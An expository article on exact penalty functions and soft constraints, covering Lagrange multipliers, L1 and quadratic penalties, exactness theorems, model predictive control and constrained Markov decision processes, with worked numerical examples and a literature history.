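# Exact penalty functions and soft constraints: from nonlinear programming and model predictive control to learned agents

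## What are hard constraints, soft constraints and penalties?

Constrained optimization is the search for the best choice that respects a set of limits. For example, an airline may look for the cheapest schedule that gives every crew its legal rest. Each limit can be given to the optimizer, the algorithm that does the searching, as a hard or a soft constraint. A *hard constraint* is a limit that every admissible solution must respect, so if no choice respects it, the problem has no solution. A *soft constraint* is a limit that a solution may exceed, but doing so adds a *penalty* to the objective, the quantity being minimized. The number that multiplies the penalty is the *penalty weight*.

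Control engineers have used both hard and soft constraints for decades, mostly in plants and machines whose behaviour they could model fairly well. People who train software agents by trial and error now also have to choose between the two, usually without such a model.

### The constrained problem

In its plainest form the problem reads:

minimize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0

Here x is what the optimizer chooses, which may be one number or many thousands. The objective f is the quantity to minimize. Maximizing a quantity is the same as minimizing its negative. The function g is negative inside the limit, zero on it and positive beyond it. For instance, a cap of 21 degrees on a temperature x becomes g(x) = x − 21. Most real problems have many constraints, each with its own g, and some also have equality constraints, such as an energy balance.

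A point is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint, and a feasible point is optimal if no feasible point has a lower f. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe assign an optimal value of plus infinity to a problem with no feasible point. This is a convention, but it fits the idea of a hard constraint as a limit with an infinite penalty for violating it. A constraint is *active* at a feasible point if g(x) = 0 there, meaning the point is on the limit.

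*Convexity* makes some of these problems tractable. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. A problem with inequality constraints is convex if f and every g are convex. In such a problem, a point that is better than all its feasible neighbours is better than every other feasible point. To see why, suppose a better feasible point existed far away. Every point on the line towards it would also be feasible and better than the original point, including the original point's neighbours, which is a contradiction. This argument fails without convexity. Boyd and Vandenberghe count the training of neural networks among large nonconvex problems. The usual methods for such problems find a point that is best in its neighbourhood but don't show how far it is from the best overall.

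### The multiplier as a price

Suppose a tenant is most comfortable at 23 °C, but the landlord, who pays for the heating, has capped the thermostat at 21 °C. Let the tenant's discomfort at a setting x be (x − 23)², which is 0 at 23 °C and 4 at 21 °C. The tenant minimizes discomfort subject to x − 21 ≤ 0. The solution is x = 21, where the constraint is active.

Raising the cap from 21 to 21.1 degrees lowers the tenant's discomfort from 4 to 1.9², or 3.61, an improvement of 0.39 for a tenth of a degree. As the increase gets smaller, the improvement approaches 4 units of discomfort per degree. This limit is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, usually written λ, which is the rate at which the best attainable objective improves as the constraint is loosened. It is also the most discomfort per degree that the tenant would accept from other sources in exchange for a slightly looser cap.

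The multiplier can also be calculated without loosening the limit. The *Lagrangian* is the objective plus the multiplier times the constraint function, here (x − 23)² + λ(x − 21). At the optimum its slope in x must be zero, so 2(21 − 23) + λ = 0 and λ = 4. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that the two methods agree if the optimal value varies smoothly with the limit and the problem has *strong duality*, meaning the best lower bound obtainable from the Lagrangian equals the true optimum. Strong duality holds for a convex problem if some point satisfies all the constraints with room to spare, but it can fail for a nonconvex problem.

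The multiplier is zero for any constraint that is not active, so a tenant who prefers 20 degrees would gain nothing from a higher cap. It is also a marginal rate, so it is only approximate for larger changes. Under strong duality, loosening a limit by u improves the objective by at most λu, and tightening it by u worsens the objective by at least λu. If the landlord lowers the cap to 20, the discomfort predicted from the multiplier is 8, and the actual discomfort is 9.

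### Slack variables and three ways of charging

The landlord could also replace the cap with a bill for any excess. The standard way to model this is with a *slack variable*, a non-negative number s that measures how far the limit is exceeded. The constraint g(x) ≤ 0 becomes g(x) ≤ s with s ≥ 0, and the objective gains a penalty on s. Any x can now satisfy this constraint if s is large enough. The penalty keeps s no larger than necessary, so at the solution s equals max(0, g(x)), which is the excess if there is one and zero otherwise.

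(The word has an older and nearly opposite use. When Boyd and Vandenberghe turn an inequality into an equality by adding a slack variable, theirs measures the room left *below* the limit. In control, and from here on, slack is the amount of violation.)

One might ask why anyone bothers with s when max(0, g(x)) could go straight into the objective. The reason is that this function has a kink at the limit, where it has no derivative, and many solvers rely on derivatives. GAMS's *Soft Constraints*, a documentation page for a widely used optimization modelling language, makes this substitution on a small problem with two variables:

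minimize −x₁² subject to log x₁ = 1, x₂² ≥ 2, 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5, and both variables non-negative

No point satisfies all the constraints, because the first requires x₁ to be about 2.72 and the third limits it to at most 5/3. GAMS therefore keeps the third constraint hard and replaces the first with a squared penalty of weight 5 and the second with a max penalty of weight 2. It then rewrites the max using an extra variable.

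As printed, however, the second penalty has the wrong sign. It is 2·max(x₂² − 2, 0), which is positive when x₂² is above 2, where the constraint is satisfied, and zero when x₂² is below 2, where it is violated. The minimum of that objective has x₂ = 0, where the violation of the second constraint is largest. With the sign corrected and the same weights, the optimum moves to x₂ = √2, which meets the second constraint exactly, and only the first constraint is violated (log x₁ is about 0.18, but the constraint requires 1). An optimizer uses only the formula, not the intention behind it, so a mistake like this produces no error message.

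Three forms of charge recur throughout the literature:

- The *L1 penalty* is the weight times the sum of the amounts by which limits are exceeded, w·max(0, g(x)) for a single limit. Machine-learning papers call the same function a hinge or ReLU penalty.
- The *quadratic penalty* is the weight times the sum of the squared excesses, w·max(0, g(x))². Small violations are very cheap under it and large ones very expensive.
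- The *weighted-sum penalty* is a fixed weight times the constrained quantity itself, charged whether or not the limit is exceeded. For the thermostat it is simply w·x.

The first two are convex whenever g is convex, so softening a convex problem with either one leaves it convex. Both are also zero within the limit. The weighted sum doesn't include the limit of 21 at all, so the landlord who uses it charges for every degree on the dial, not only those beyond the limit.

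The table gives the setting that minimizes the tenant's discomfort plus the bill. (The weights in the quadratic row are per squared degree, so they do not compare directly with the others.)

| Rule | Prefers 23°, weight 2 | Prefers 23°, weight 6 | Prefers 20°, weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap at 21° | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| L1 penalty | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Quadratic penalty | 21.67 | 21.29 | 20 |
| Weighted-sum penalty | 22 | 20 | 17 |

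At weight 2, the L1 penalty and the weighted sum give the same answer, since above the cap both add 2 units per extra degree. At weight 6, the tenant chooses the cap under the L1 penalty, which adds nothing below it, but goes one degree below the cap under the weighted sum. I think the last column shows the worse case, because the weighted sum leaves a tenant who would never have broken the limit three degrees colder than they would like.

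The weighted sum gives 21 degrees for the first tenant at only one weight, 4, which is the Lagrange multiplier. This is because the Lagrangian is itself a weighted sum, apart from a constant that does not affect the choice. The lecture notes *Lagrange Duality* describe it as relaxing hard constraints by penalizing each violation, but the same term also rewards every degree below the cap. The weight therefore has to be exactly right, and the right weight depends on the tenant. For one who prefers 22 degrees, it is 2. Boyd and Vandenberghe treat fixed weights as a way to combine several objectives, and they suit that purpose. Each set of positive weights yields a trade-off in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, but that trade-off may not respect a given limit.

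The weight on an L1 penalty can be chosen less precisely, since any weight above a finite threshold gives the tenant's constrained answer. A penalty with this property is an *exact penalty function*. In control, *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* describes exactness as the guarantee that all constraints will hold whenever that is possible, and notes that this guarantee can be lost if the linear term is too small.

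### Model predictive control

The thermostat problem needs solving once. A controller faces a new problem every few seconds or minutes, because the system moves and the world disturbs it. *Model predictive control* (MPC) handles this by running an optimization in a loop:

1. Measure the current state of the system.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of inputs over the next N steps, the *horizon*, that has the lowest predicted cost and respects the limits.
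3. Apply the first input of that sequence and discard the rest.
4. At the next step, return to 1.

The controller discards most of each plan because the later inputs rest on predictions that the next measurement will correct. The *C21 MPC Lecture Notes* call this a receding horizon, since the end of the plan moves one step further into the future with each new plan.

Jones, Borrelli and Morari (2015), in *MPC Part I*, write the problem in step 2 as minimizing the sum of a stage cost q(x, u) over the horizon, where, as is usual in the control literature, x is now the state of the system and u is the input the controller chooses. The minimization is subject to four conditions. The plan starts from the measured state; each state follows from the one before through the model, x₊ = Ax + Bu; every state stays in a permitted set X; and every input stays in a permitted set U. Jones and colleagues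 say the commercial reason for using predictive control is that it can run a plant closer to its limits, where it often performs best, while a classical controller, designed without knowledge of the constraints, needs a set point far from them.

The sets U and X contain different kinds of limit. Consider a controller that heats a room with a 2-kilowatt heater and should keep the temperature between 19 and 21 degrees. The heater's range is an actuator limit, so a plan that uses 3 kilowatts cannot be carried out. The temperature band is a limit on the state, and if someone opens a window in January, the room may fall below 19 degrees even with the heater at full power. A controller with a hard lower limit then has no admissible plan, whereas one with a soft limit still has a best available plan, presumably full power.

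For this reason, practitioners commonly keep input limits hard and soften limits on states and outputs (the measured quantities). Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, instead distinguish physical limitations from desired specifications. They place critical bounds on safe operation in the first group, so a limit on the state can also be hard. For soft limits, they describe the usual method of adding a slack variable at every predicted step and penalizing the slacks in the cost. Their own penalty combines a squared term with a linear one.

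### Policies and limits on average cost

A learned agent typically does its optimizing in advance, through training that produces a *policy*, a rule that maps each observed situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The training signal is a *reward*, a number received at each step. *Discounting* multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a second number per step, a cost, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit d. This constraint is hard in the sense that no admissible policy may break it, but it limits only the average over runs, so individual runs can exceed d many times over. For example, if one run in a hundred incurs a cost of 50 and the others none, the average is 0.5,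 and the policy satisfies a limit of 1.

A designer who would rather not impose the constraint can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train on the difference, just as the landlord bills the tenant for every degree. Alternatively, the designer can penalize only the excess over the limit, as the L1 penalty does, and hope that the weight is large enough to prevent violations. This was easy to check in the tenant's case, because the discomfort function was known and the optimum took one line of algebra. For a plant under disturbance or a policy trained from samples, the corresponding function may not be known and the optimum may be hard to compute. When does penalizing a violation have the same effect as forbidding it, and what happens when it doesn't?

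## When does a penalty give exactly the same answer as a constraint?

A penalty gives the same answer as a constraint if any violation adds at least as much penalty as it improves the objective. The Lagrange multiplier measures the improvement per unit of violation, and the penalty weight sets the penalty per unit, so in a convex problem it is enough to check that the weight is at least as large as the multiplier. Without convexity, this check is valid only near the solution. In some problems the improvement per unit has no finite bound, so no finite weight is large enough.

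### One limit and two penalties

Take the problem:

minimize (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1

The solution is x = 1. The objective has slope 2(1 − 2) = −2 there, so the multiplier is 2.

With an L1 penalty of weight ρ, the optimizer minimizes (x − 2)² + ρ·max(0, x − 1) over all x. Above the limit x = 1, this function has slope 2(x − 2) + ρ, which is zero at x = 2 − ρ/2. If ρ is below 2, that point lies above the limit and is the minimizer, so a weight of 1 gives x = 1.5. For every ρ of 2 or more, the function rises everywhere above the limit and the minimizer is x = 1.

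With a quadratic penalty of weight μ, the function is (x − 2)² + μ·max(0, x − 1)². For x > 1, its slope is 2(x − 2) + 2μ(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1 + 1/(1 + μ). The violation is therefore 1/(1 + μ), which shrinks as μ grows but never reaches zero.

| Weight | Minimizer with L1 penalty | Minimizer with quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.01 |
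| 999 | 1 | 1.001 |

The difference comes from the slope of each penalty at the limit. Just past x = 1, the objective falls at a rate of 2. The L1 penalty's slope jumps from 0 to ρ there, so even the smallest violation adds ρ per unit. The quadratic penalty has slope 2μ(x − 1), which is zero at the limit. At μ = 100, a step of 0.001 past the limit lowers the objective by about 0.002 and adds only 0.0001 in penalty. A larger μ shrinks the range of violations that lower the total but doesn't eliminate it.

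In a convex problem, this slope at zero violation is the only feature of a penalty that affects whether it is exact. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces this result to a 1975 paper by Dimitri Bertsekas. For example, the penalty ρs + μs² on an excess s has slope ρ at s = 0, so the linear term alone determines whether the penalty is exact. The squared term only penalizes large violations more heavily. A mixed penalty like the one Zeilinger and colleagues use in predictive control can therefore still be exact.

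The slope of the quadratic penalty does still approach the multiplier, however. In the example, the slope at the penalized problem's minimizer is 2μ/(1 + μ), which approaches the multiplier, 2, as μ grows. Bertsekas and Koksal (2000) use this as a method of proof in *Enhanced Optimality Conditions and Exact Penalty Functions*. They let the weight of a quadratic penalty go to infinity and obtain the multipliers from the limit of weight times violation.

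According to Burke, it was still controversial in 1991 whether algorithms should use these functions at all, because the kink can cause the *Maratos effect*, in which an algorithm loses its fast convergence near the solution. Some researchers developed corrections for this. Others designed differentiable exact penalties, which is possible because these are not simply the objective plus a term that penalizes the violation. Several of them also include an estimate of the multiplier.

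### The theorem for convex problems

Now let there be several constraints, g₁(x) ≤ 0 to gₘ(x) ≤ 0, with f and every gᵢ convex. Let x\* be a solution and λ₁ to λₘ its multipliers, and let λmax be the largest of them. The L1 penalty function is

P(x) = f(x) + ρ·V(x), where V(x) = Σ max(0, gᵢ(x)) is the total violation.

Mangasarian (1983), in *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, proves two statements about it:

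1. If ρ ≥ λmax, then x\* minimizes P.
2. If ρ > λmax, then every minimizer of P is feasible and solves the constrained problem.

The proof requires that x\* minimize the Lagrangian, f(x) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(x), over all x, feasible or not. The condition for strong duality, that some point satisfies every constraint with strict inequality, guarantees this. Mangasarian shows that only the nonlinear constraints need to hold strictly, so a problem with only linear constraints needs no extra condition.

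Suppose that ρ ≥ λmax, and compare x\* with any other point x:

- P(x\*) = f(x\*), because x\* breaks no limit.
- f(x\*) ≤ f(x) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(x), because x\* minimizes the Lagrangian, and the Lagrangian equals f(x\*) at x\* (a constraint that is not active has a multiplier of zero).
- f(x) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(x) ≤ f(x) + Σ λᵢ·max(0, gᵢ(x)), because no multiplier is negative, so replacing a negative gᵢ(x) with zero cannot lower the sum.
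- f(x) + Σ λᵢ·max(0, gᵢ(x)) ≤ f(x) + ρ·V(x) = P(x), because no multiplier exceeds ρ.

Together these give P(x\*) ≤ P(x), which is statement 1.

For statement 2, suppose that ρ > λmax and that some minimizer x̂ of P breaks a limit, so that V(x̂) > 0. Statement 1 with the weight set to λmax gives f(x\*) ≤ f(x̂) + λmax·V(x̂), which is strictly less than f(x̂) + ρ·V(x̂) = P(x̂). Since x\* is feasible, P(x\*) = f(x\*) < P(x̂), which contradicts the assumption that x̂ minimizes P. Every minimizer of P is therefore feasible, and because P equals f at every feasible point, it also minimizes f over the feasible points.

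When ρ = λmax exactly, the constrained solution minimizes P, but infeasible points may minimize it too. For example, the problem of minimizing −x subject to x ≤ 1 has a multiplier of 1. With a weight of 1, P equals −1 at every x ≥ 1, so a solver could return x = 1,000 as a valid minimizer of P. This cannot happen in the (x − 2)² problem because its objective curves upwards, so P has only one minimizer. In general, the weight should be strictly above the threshold.

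The theorem assumes that the constrained problem has a solution. Mangasarian has another result without this assumption, which shows that any point that minimizes P at one sufficiently large weight also solves the constrained problem. That result still requires a feasible point to exist. Its threshold for the weight is at least as high as the theorem's, and Mangasarian acknowledges that it is difficult to compute in general. If no point is feasible, as in the GAMS problem, P may well have a minimizer, but that minimizer must break at least one limit at any weight.

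### Several limits at once

The L1 penalty sums the constraint violations. An alternative is to penalize only the largest violation, using ρ·max(0, g₁(x), …, gₘ(x)). The threshold for ρ is then the sum of the multipliers rather than the largest of them.

For example, minimizing (x₁ − 2.5)² + (x₂ − 3)² subject to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives multipliers of 3 and 4. The L1 penalty counts each violation separately, so any weight above 4 enforces both limits. A penalty on the largest violation counts only one violation when both variables exceed their limits by the same amount. The objective initially falls at a combined rate of 7 as they do so, so a weight below 7 is too small to enforce both limits. With a weight of 6, the L1 penalty gives x₁ = x₂ = 1, whereas the penalty on the largest violation gives x₁ = x₂ = 1.25.

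Both thresholds are cases of one rule. If the penalty is ρ times a norm of the violations, the threshold for ρ is the dual norm of the multipliers. A *norm* measures the size of a list of numbers, for example by the sum of their absolute values, the largest absolute value, or the square root of the sum of their squares. The *dual norm* of λ is the smallest number that, multiplied by the norm of v, is at least Σ λᵢvᵢ for every v. The proof changes only in its last inequality, which uses this bound instead of the fact that no multiplier exceeds ρ.

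| What the penalty charges for | Threshold | With multipliers 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the violations (L1) | Largest multiplier | 4 |
| Largest violation | Sum of the multipliers | 7 |
| Square root of the sum of squared violations | Square root of the sum of squared multipliers | 5 |

The penalty in the last row is easy to confuse with the quadratic penalty, but it includes a square root. For a single constraint, the root of the squared violation is just the violation, so the penalty has a kink. This makes it exact at a finite weight, unlike the quadratic penalty.

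Multipliers are not always unique. If the original example includes the constraint x ≤ 1 twice, any two non-negative numbers that add up to 2 are valid multipliers. Burke shows that the set of multipliers with the smallest dual norm determines the threshold. Here those multipliers are 1 and 1, so the L1 threshold falls from 2 to 1. The lower threshold is enough because the penalty now counts each violation twice. The threshold also depends on units. Rewriting a limit in grams instead of kilograms makes every violation a thousand times larger and the multiplier a thousand times smaller.

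### Setting the weight without knowing the multipliers

The theorem would be of little use if the only way to find the threshold were to solve the constrained problem first. Fortunately, a point well inside the limits gives an upper bound. Suppose x₀ satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least m, so that each gᵢ(x₀) ≤ −m. Since x\* minimizes the Lagrangian,

f(x\*) ≤ f(x₀) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(x₀) ≤ f(x₀) − m·Σ λᵢ

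and therefore Σ λᵢ ≤ (f(x₀) − f(x\*))/m. Mangasarian uses this bound to show that λmax is always below an older threshold by Willard Zangwill, which has the same form with 1 added to the numerator. Because it limits the sum of the multipliers, it also limits the largest one.

The optimal value f(x\*) is normally unknown, but any lower bound on it can replace it. In the example with (x − 2)², the objective is never negative, so 0 is a lower bound. The point x₀ = 0 has an objective of 4 and a margin of 1, which gives a multiplier bound of (4 − 0)/1 = 4. This is twice the true multiplier, so any weight above 4 is enough. If the lower bound on f(x\*) is poor and the margin is small, the multiplier bound can be far too high. Choosing a weight for a controller is harder still, because the multipliers change with the measured state and one weight has to be large enough for all of them.

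### Nonconvex problems and calmness

For a nonconvex problem, x\* may not minimize the Lagrangian over all x. The proof above then fails, but a local version of the result still holds. Burke credits its most widely cited form to a 1979 paper by Shih-Ping Han and Olvi Mangasarian. Suppose x\* is a strict local solution, meaning that it is strictly better than every other feasible point nearby. Suppose also that the *Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition* holds at x\*. When all the constraints are inequalities, this condition means that some direction leads from x\* strictly inside every active limit, judging by the slopes of the constraint functions. With equality constraints, their slopes must also be independent of one another, and the direction must keep them satisfied to first order. Under these two assumptions, x\* is a local minimizer of the penalty function for every weight above some finite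 value, whichever norm the penalty uses.

This guarantee is only local. For example, minimizing −x² with x between 0 and 1 gives x = 1, with a multiplier of 2 on the upper limit. Suppose the lower limit stays hard and the upper one is replaced by an L1 penalty. At a weight of 10, x = 1 is better than every other allowed point below x = 9, but beyond 9 the penalized total is lower than at x = 1. At weight ρ the crossing is at x = ρ − 1, so no finite weight is enough for all x. If x also has a hard upper bound of 5, any weight above 6 is enough. Hard bounds on the variables, such as the range of an actuator, can therefore extend a local guarantee to every point the optimizer can choose.

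The Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition is sufficient but not necessary. A condition that is both is *calmness*, which the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar formulated. For one constraint, the problem is calm at x\* if there are a number ρ ≥ 0 and a radius ε > 0 such that

f(x) + ρ·|u| ≥ f(x\*)

for every x within ε of x\* and every u for which g(x) ≤ u. The number u is a change to the limit, so in words, loosening the limit by u cannot improve the objective near x\* by more than ρ times u. In the example with (x − 2)², loosening the limit from 1 to 1 + u lowers the best objective from 1 to (1 − u)², an improvement of 2u − u². This is never more than 2u, so the problem is calm with ρ = 2. A problem is not calm if ever smaller loosenings bring ever larger improvements per unit, as when a millionth of a unit of slack improves the objective by a thousandth and the ratio keeps growing.

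Burke (1991), in *Calmness and Exact Penalization*, proves that x\* is a local minimizer of the penalty function at weight ρ if and only if the problem is calm at x\* with that same ρ. The argument is short:

- Suppose the problem is calm, and take any x near x\*. The smallest loosening that admits x is max(0, g(x)). Putting this in place of u gives f(x) + ρ·max(0, g(x)) ≥ f(x\*), so x\* is a local minimizer of the penalty function.
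- Suppose instead that x\* is a local minimizer of the penalty function. Any u that admits x satisfies |u| ≥ max(0, g(x)), so f(x) + ρ·|u| is at least f(x\*), and the problem is calm.

Frank Clarke had already shown that calmness implies some finite exact weight. Burke adds the converse and the equality of the two constants, and acknowledges that Lionel Thibault proved similar equivalences in a 1975 thesis. The result is close to a restatement. It turns a question about penalties into a question about how the best objective value changes when a constraint's limit moves, but one still has to answer that question for each problem. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) reports that the literature contains almost no necessary conditions for exactness other than calmness.

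Calmness is at least common. Suppose the constraints are finitely many and continuous, the objective does not jump upward in the limit, and the optimal value stays bounded as the constraint limits vary over some range. Burke proves that the problem is then calm for a dense set of constraint limits in that range, so an arbitrarily small change to those limits can turn a problem that is not calm into one that is. However, the theorem does not bound the penalty weight that the adjusted problem needs.

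In practice it is easier to check a *constraint qualification*, a condition on the constraints that guarantees a finite weight. A theorem of Clarke's helps explain why such conditions work. Suppose the objective never changes by more than K per unit of distance. From any infeasible x, moving to the nearest feasible point raises the objective by at most K times the distance, and no feasible point is better than x\*. A penalty of K times the distance to the feasible set is therefore exact, with or without convexity. An optimizer can rarely compute this distance and has only the constraint functions to work with. A constraint qualification such as Mangasarian–Fromovitz ensures that, near x\*, the distance is at most some constant a times the violation. Burke shows that a weight of a times K is then enough locally.

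Bertsekas and Koksal bring the main qualifications together under a demanding standard. For every smooth objective that has a strict local solution at the given point, some finite weight must make the penalty exact, whereas calmness concerns one objective at a time. They credit Tomasz Pietrzykowski with the case in which the slopes of the active constraints are linearly independent. Their own results include the case of linear equalities with concave inequalities, which covers all linear constraints. They also introduce a more general property, *pseudonormality*, which all these qualifications imply and which is enough for an exact penalty.

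### From big-M to stochastic gradients

The oldest version of the idea is the *big-M method* for linear programs, in which the objective and constraints are all linear. The usual method for solving these problems needs a feasible starting point, which can be hard to find. The big-M method adds an artificial variable to each constraint to absorb any violation, then gives these variables a very large coefficient M in the objective so that the optimizer drives them to zero. The artificial variables are slack variables in the sense used here, and Mangasarian proves that the method is equivalent to the L1 penalty. Textbooks required M to be "sufficiently large", and Mangasarian, who knew of no earlier thresholds for the method, points out that the largest multiplier gives a precise one. Burke traced big-M back to a 1953 book by Charnes, Cooper and Henderson but could not find its origin, and was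 unsure whether it inspired the later work on nonlinear problems.

That work began almost simultaneously in the Soviet Union and the United States. *Doklady* received Eremin (1967), *The method of “penalties” in convex programming*, on 24 May 1966 and printed it the following year, which probably explains why the literature gives both dates. Ivan Eremin proved that a solution with known multipliers minimizes the L1 penalty function at any weight above the largest multiplier. In Eremin (2008), *Author’s results on Mathematical Programming in retrospect*, he lists the discovery of exact penalty functions first among his priority results. In *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* (1967), Zangwill starts from a method that solves a sequence of unconstrained problems and observes that one such problem is enough in the concave case (the convex case here, since Zangwill maximizes). His threshold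 requires only a strictly feasible point, not the multipliers, and Burke considers the result somewhat deeper than Eremin's because it can be used to prove that multipliers exist.

Pietrzykowski extended the theory to nonconvex problems in 1969, and a year later David Luenberger applied exact penalties to optimal control. In 1978 Christakis Charalambous was the first to use general norms. Janesch and Santos later showed, in *Exact Penalty Methods with Constrained Subproblems*, that the main theorem still holds when the penalty covers only some of the constraints and the rest stay hard. In the convex case, this follows from the proof above if x is restricted to points that satisfy the hard constraints. A controller with hard limits on its inputs and soft limits on its states needs this version of the theorem.

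Exact penalties have recently been extended to optimizers that use only random estimates of the objective's slope, such as those that process a large dataset in small random batches. Jastrzębski and Pytlak (2026), in *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems*, keep one convex set of constraints hard and put an exact penalty on all the others. They prove that their algorithm converges with probability 1 to a solution of the constrained problem if the penalty weight is large enough, the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the penalized problem is *variationally coherent*. Roughly, this means that from any point that is not a solution, a small step straight towards a solution lowers the penalized objective. Some nonconvex problems have this property, but users must verify it for each penalized function.

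Jastrzębski and Pytlak also give a rule that raises the weight during the run, multiplying it by a fixed factor whenever it doesn't produce enough descent for the remaining violation. They prove that the weight stays bounded, so it increases only finitely many times. For this part they assume exact slopes for the objective and no hard set. The experiments are small, mostly on functions of two variables, and convergence is slow on a larger standard test problem. In their formulation only the objective is random, and the algorithm can evaluate the constraint functions exactly.

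## When does the equivalence between penalty and constraint fail?

The equivalence fails if the solution has no Lagrange multiplier or if the constraints conflict. Without convexity, it can also fail at penalty weights well above the multiplier. Even where the equivalence holds, the penalized objective can be hard to minimize numerically.

### Problems without a multiplier

Consider the problem:

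minimize x subject to x² ≤ 0

Suppose the problem is to minimize x subject to x² ≤ 0. Both functions are convex, and the solution is x = 0, the only feasible point. Since x² is never negative, the L1 penalty function with weight ρ is x + ρx². Its slope, 1 + 2ρx, is zero at the minimizer, x = −1/(2ρ). A weight of 10 gives x = −0.05, and a weight of 1,000 gives x = −0.0005. The minimizer gets closer to zero as the weight grows but violates the constraint at every finite weight.

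Loosening the limit to x² ≤ u moves the best choice to x = −√u, which improves the objective by 1/√u per unit of loosening. This rate grows without bound as u shrinks to zero, so the problem is not calm. It also has no multiplier, because the Lagrangian x + λx² has slope 1 at x = 0 for every λ.

The failure comes from how the constraint is written. The constraint |x| ≤ 0 allows the same single point, but its penalty function, x + ρ|x|, is minimized at zero for every weight ρ above 1. Changing the limit slightly also restores a multiplier, as Burke's result on dense sets of calm problems suggests, but the multiplier may be very large. It is 50 for x² ≤ 0.0001 and 500 for x² ≤ 0.000001.

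De Marchi and Themelis (2024), in *A penalty barrier framework for nonconvex constrained optimization*, tested an algorithm on a related two-variable problem: minimize x₁ subject to x₁² + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. Their algorithm raises the penalty weight whenever the violation isn't shrinking fast enough. It reached a solution within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ from all 100 random starting points, but the weight kept growing in every run. With a plain L1 penalty, the violation would be 1/(4ρ²), so meeting that tolerance would take a weight of about 1,600. At that weight, x₁ would be about −0.0003, while its true optimal value is 0, so the error in x₁ would be about 3,000 times the tolerance.

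The same algorithm never had to raise the weight above its initial value of 1 on a much larger nonconvex problem, filling in a table of film ratings with up to 47,745 two-sided limits on the predicted ratings. The tolerance was looser, at 10⁻³. Convexity alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an algorithm will need a very large weight.

### Nonconvex problems

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use a small example, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova, to argue against fixed weighted sums in deep learning:

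minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2

Here ε is between 0 and 1. On this interval cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest feasible x, arcsin ε. The multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²).

The weighted-sum penalty turns this into minimizing cos x + c·sin x. That function is concave on the interval, so its minimum must be at one of the ends. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. A weight below 1 therefore gives π/2, where the constraint function is largest, and a weight above 1 gives 0, where the objective is worst. At a weight of exactly 1, both ends are minimizers. No weight, including the multiplier, gives arcsin ε.

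Plotting cos x against sin x shows why the equivalence fails. The possible outcomes form a quarter of a circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two amounts to sliding a straight line towards the origin until it is about to leave the arc, and the last point it touches is always an end of the arc.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the violation from their critique, and they do not work out what an L1 penalty does here. The calculation is short. Take ε = 0.5, so that the solution is x = π/6, the objective there is √3/2 (about 0.866) and the multiplier is 1/√3 (about 0.58). The penalty function is

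P(x) = cos x + ρ·max(0, sin x − 0.5)

1. Up to π/6 the penalty is zero and cos x is falling, so the best point in this range is π/6, with P = 0.866.
2. Just beyond π/6 the slope of P is −sin x + ρ·cos x, or −0.5 + 0.866ρ. This is positive if ρ is above 0.58, which makes π/6 a local minimizer.
3. From π/6 to π/2, P is concave, so its minimum over this range is at one of the two ends. At π/2 the objective is 0 and the violation is 0.5, so P = ρ/2.
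4. The solution π/6 is therefore a global minimizer only if ρ/2 ≥ √3/2, which means ρ ≥ √3, or about 1.73.

For penalty weights between 0.58 and 1.73, the constrained solution is a local minimizer of the penalty function, but the global minimizer violates the limit by as much as the variable's interval allows.

| Weight | Weighted-sum minimizer | Global minimizer with L1 penalty | Is π/6 a local minimizer with L1 penalty? |
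|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | π/2 | π/2 | No |
| 1 | 0 and π/2 | π/2 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0 | π/2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | π/6 | Yes |

For a general ε, the same steps give a global threshold of √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), which is 1 + 1/ε times the multiplier. The multiplier therefore underestimates the threshold by a larger factor as the limit tightens. At ε = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.10 and the global threshold is 1.11, eleven times as high. The two differ because the multiplier measures the gain per unit of a small violation, but a large violation gains more per unit here.

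A weight above the global threshold doesn't guarantee that an algorithm finds the solution. The slope of P at π/2 (about 1.57) is −1 at every weight, so π/2 is always a local minimizer. At a weight of 2, P rises from π/6 until x is about 1.11 and then falls. An algorithm that only moves downhill in small steps will end at π/2 if it starts beyond 1.11. Raising the weight to 10 moves this point to 1.47, but at any finite weight some starting points still lead to π/2.

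*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* calls a penalty exact only if, above some finite weight, the global minimizers of the penalty function are the same points as the global solutions of the constrained problem. Its sequel, *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018), proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for exactness. The penalty function must have a lower bound at some weight, and the penalty must be exact among points whose violation is below some positive δ. These conditions suffice because each extra unit of weight adds at least δ to the penalty function's value at any point with a violation of δ or more, so a large enough weight makes all such points worse than the solution.

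In the cosine example with δ = 0.25, the objective is never negative, so a weight above 0.866/0.25, or 3.46, rules out every violation of 0.25 or more. Ruling out smaller violations requires a weight of only about 0.82, so any weight above 3.46 is enough, although 3.46 is twice the true threshold.

### Limits that cannot all be met

When limits conflict, the penalty weights determine which of them the penalized solution breaks and by how much.

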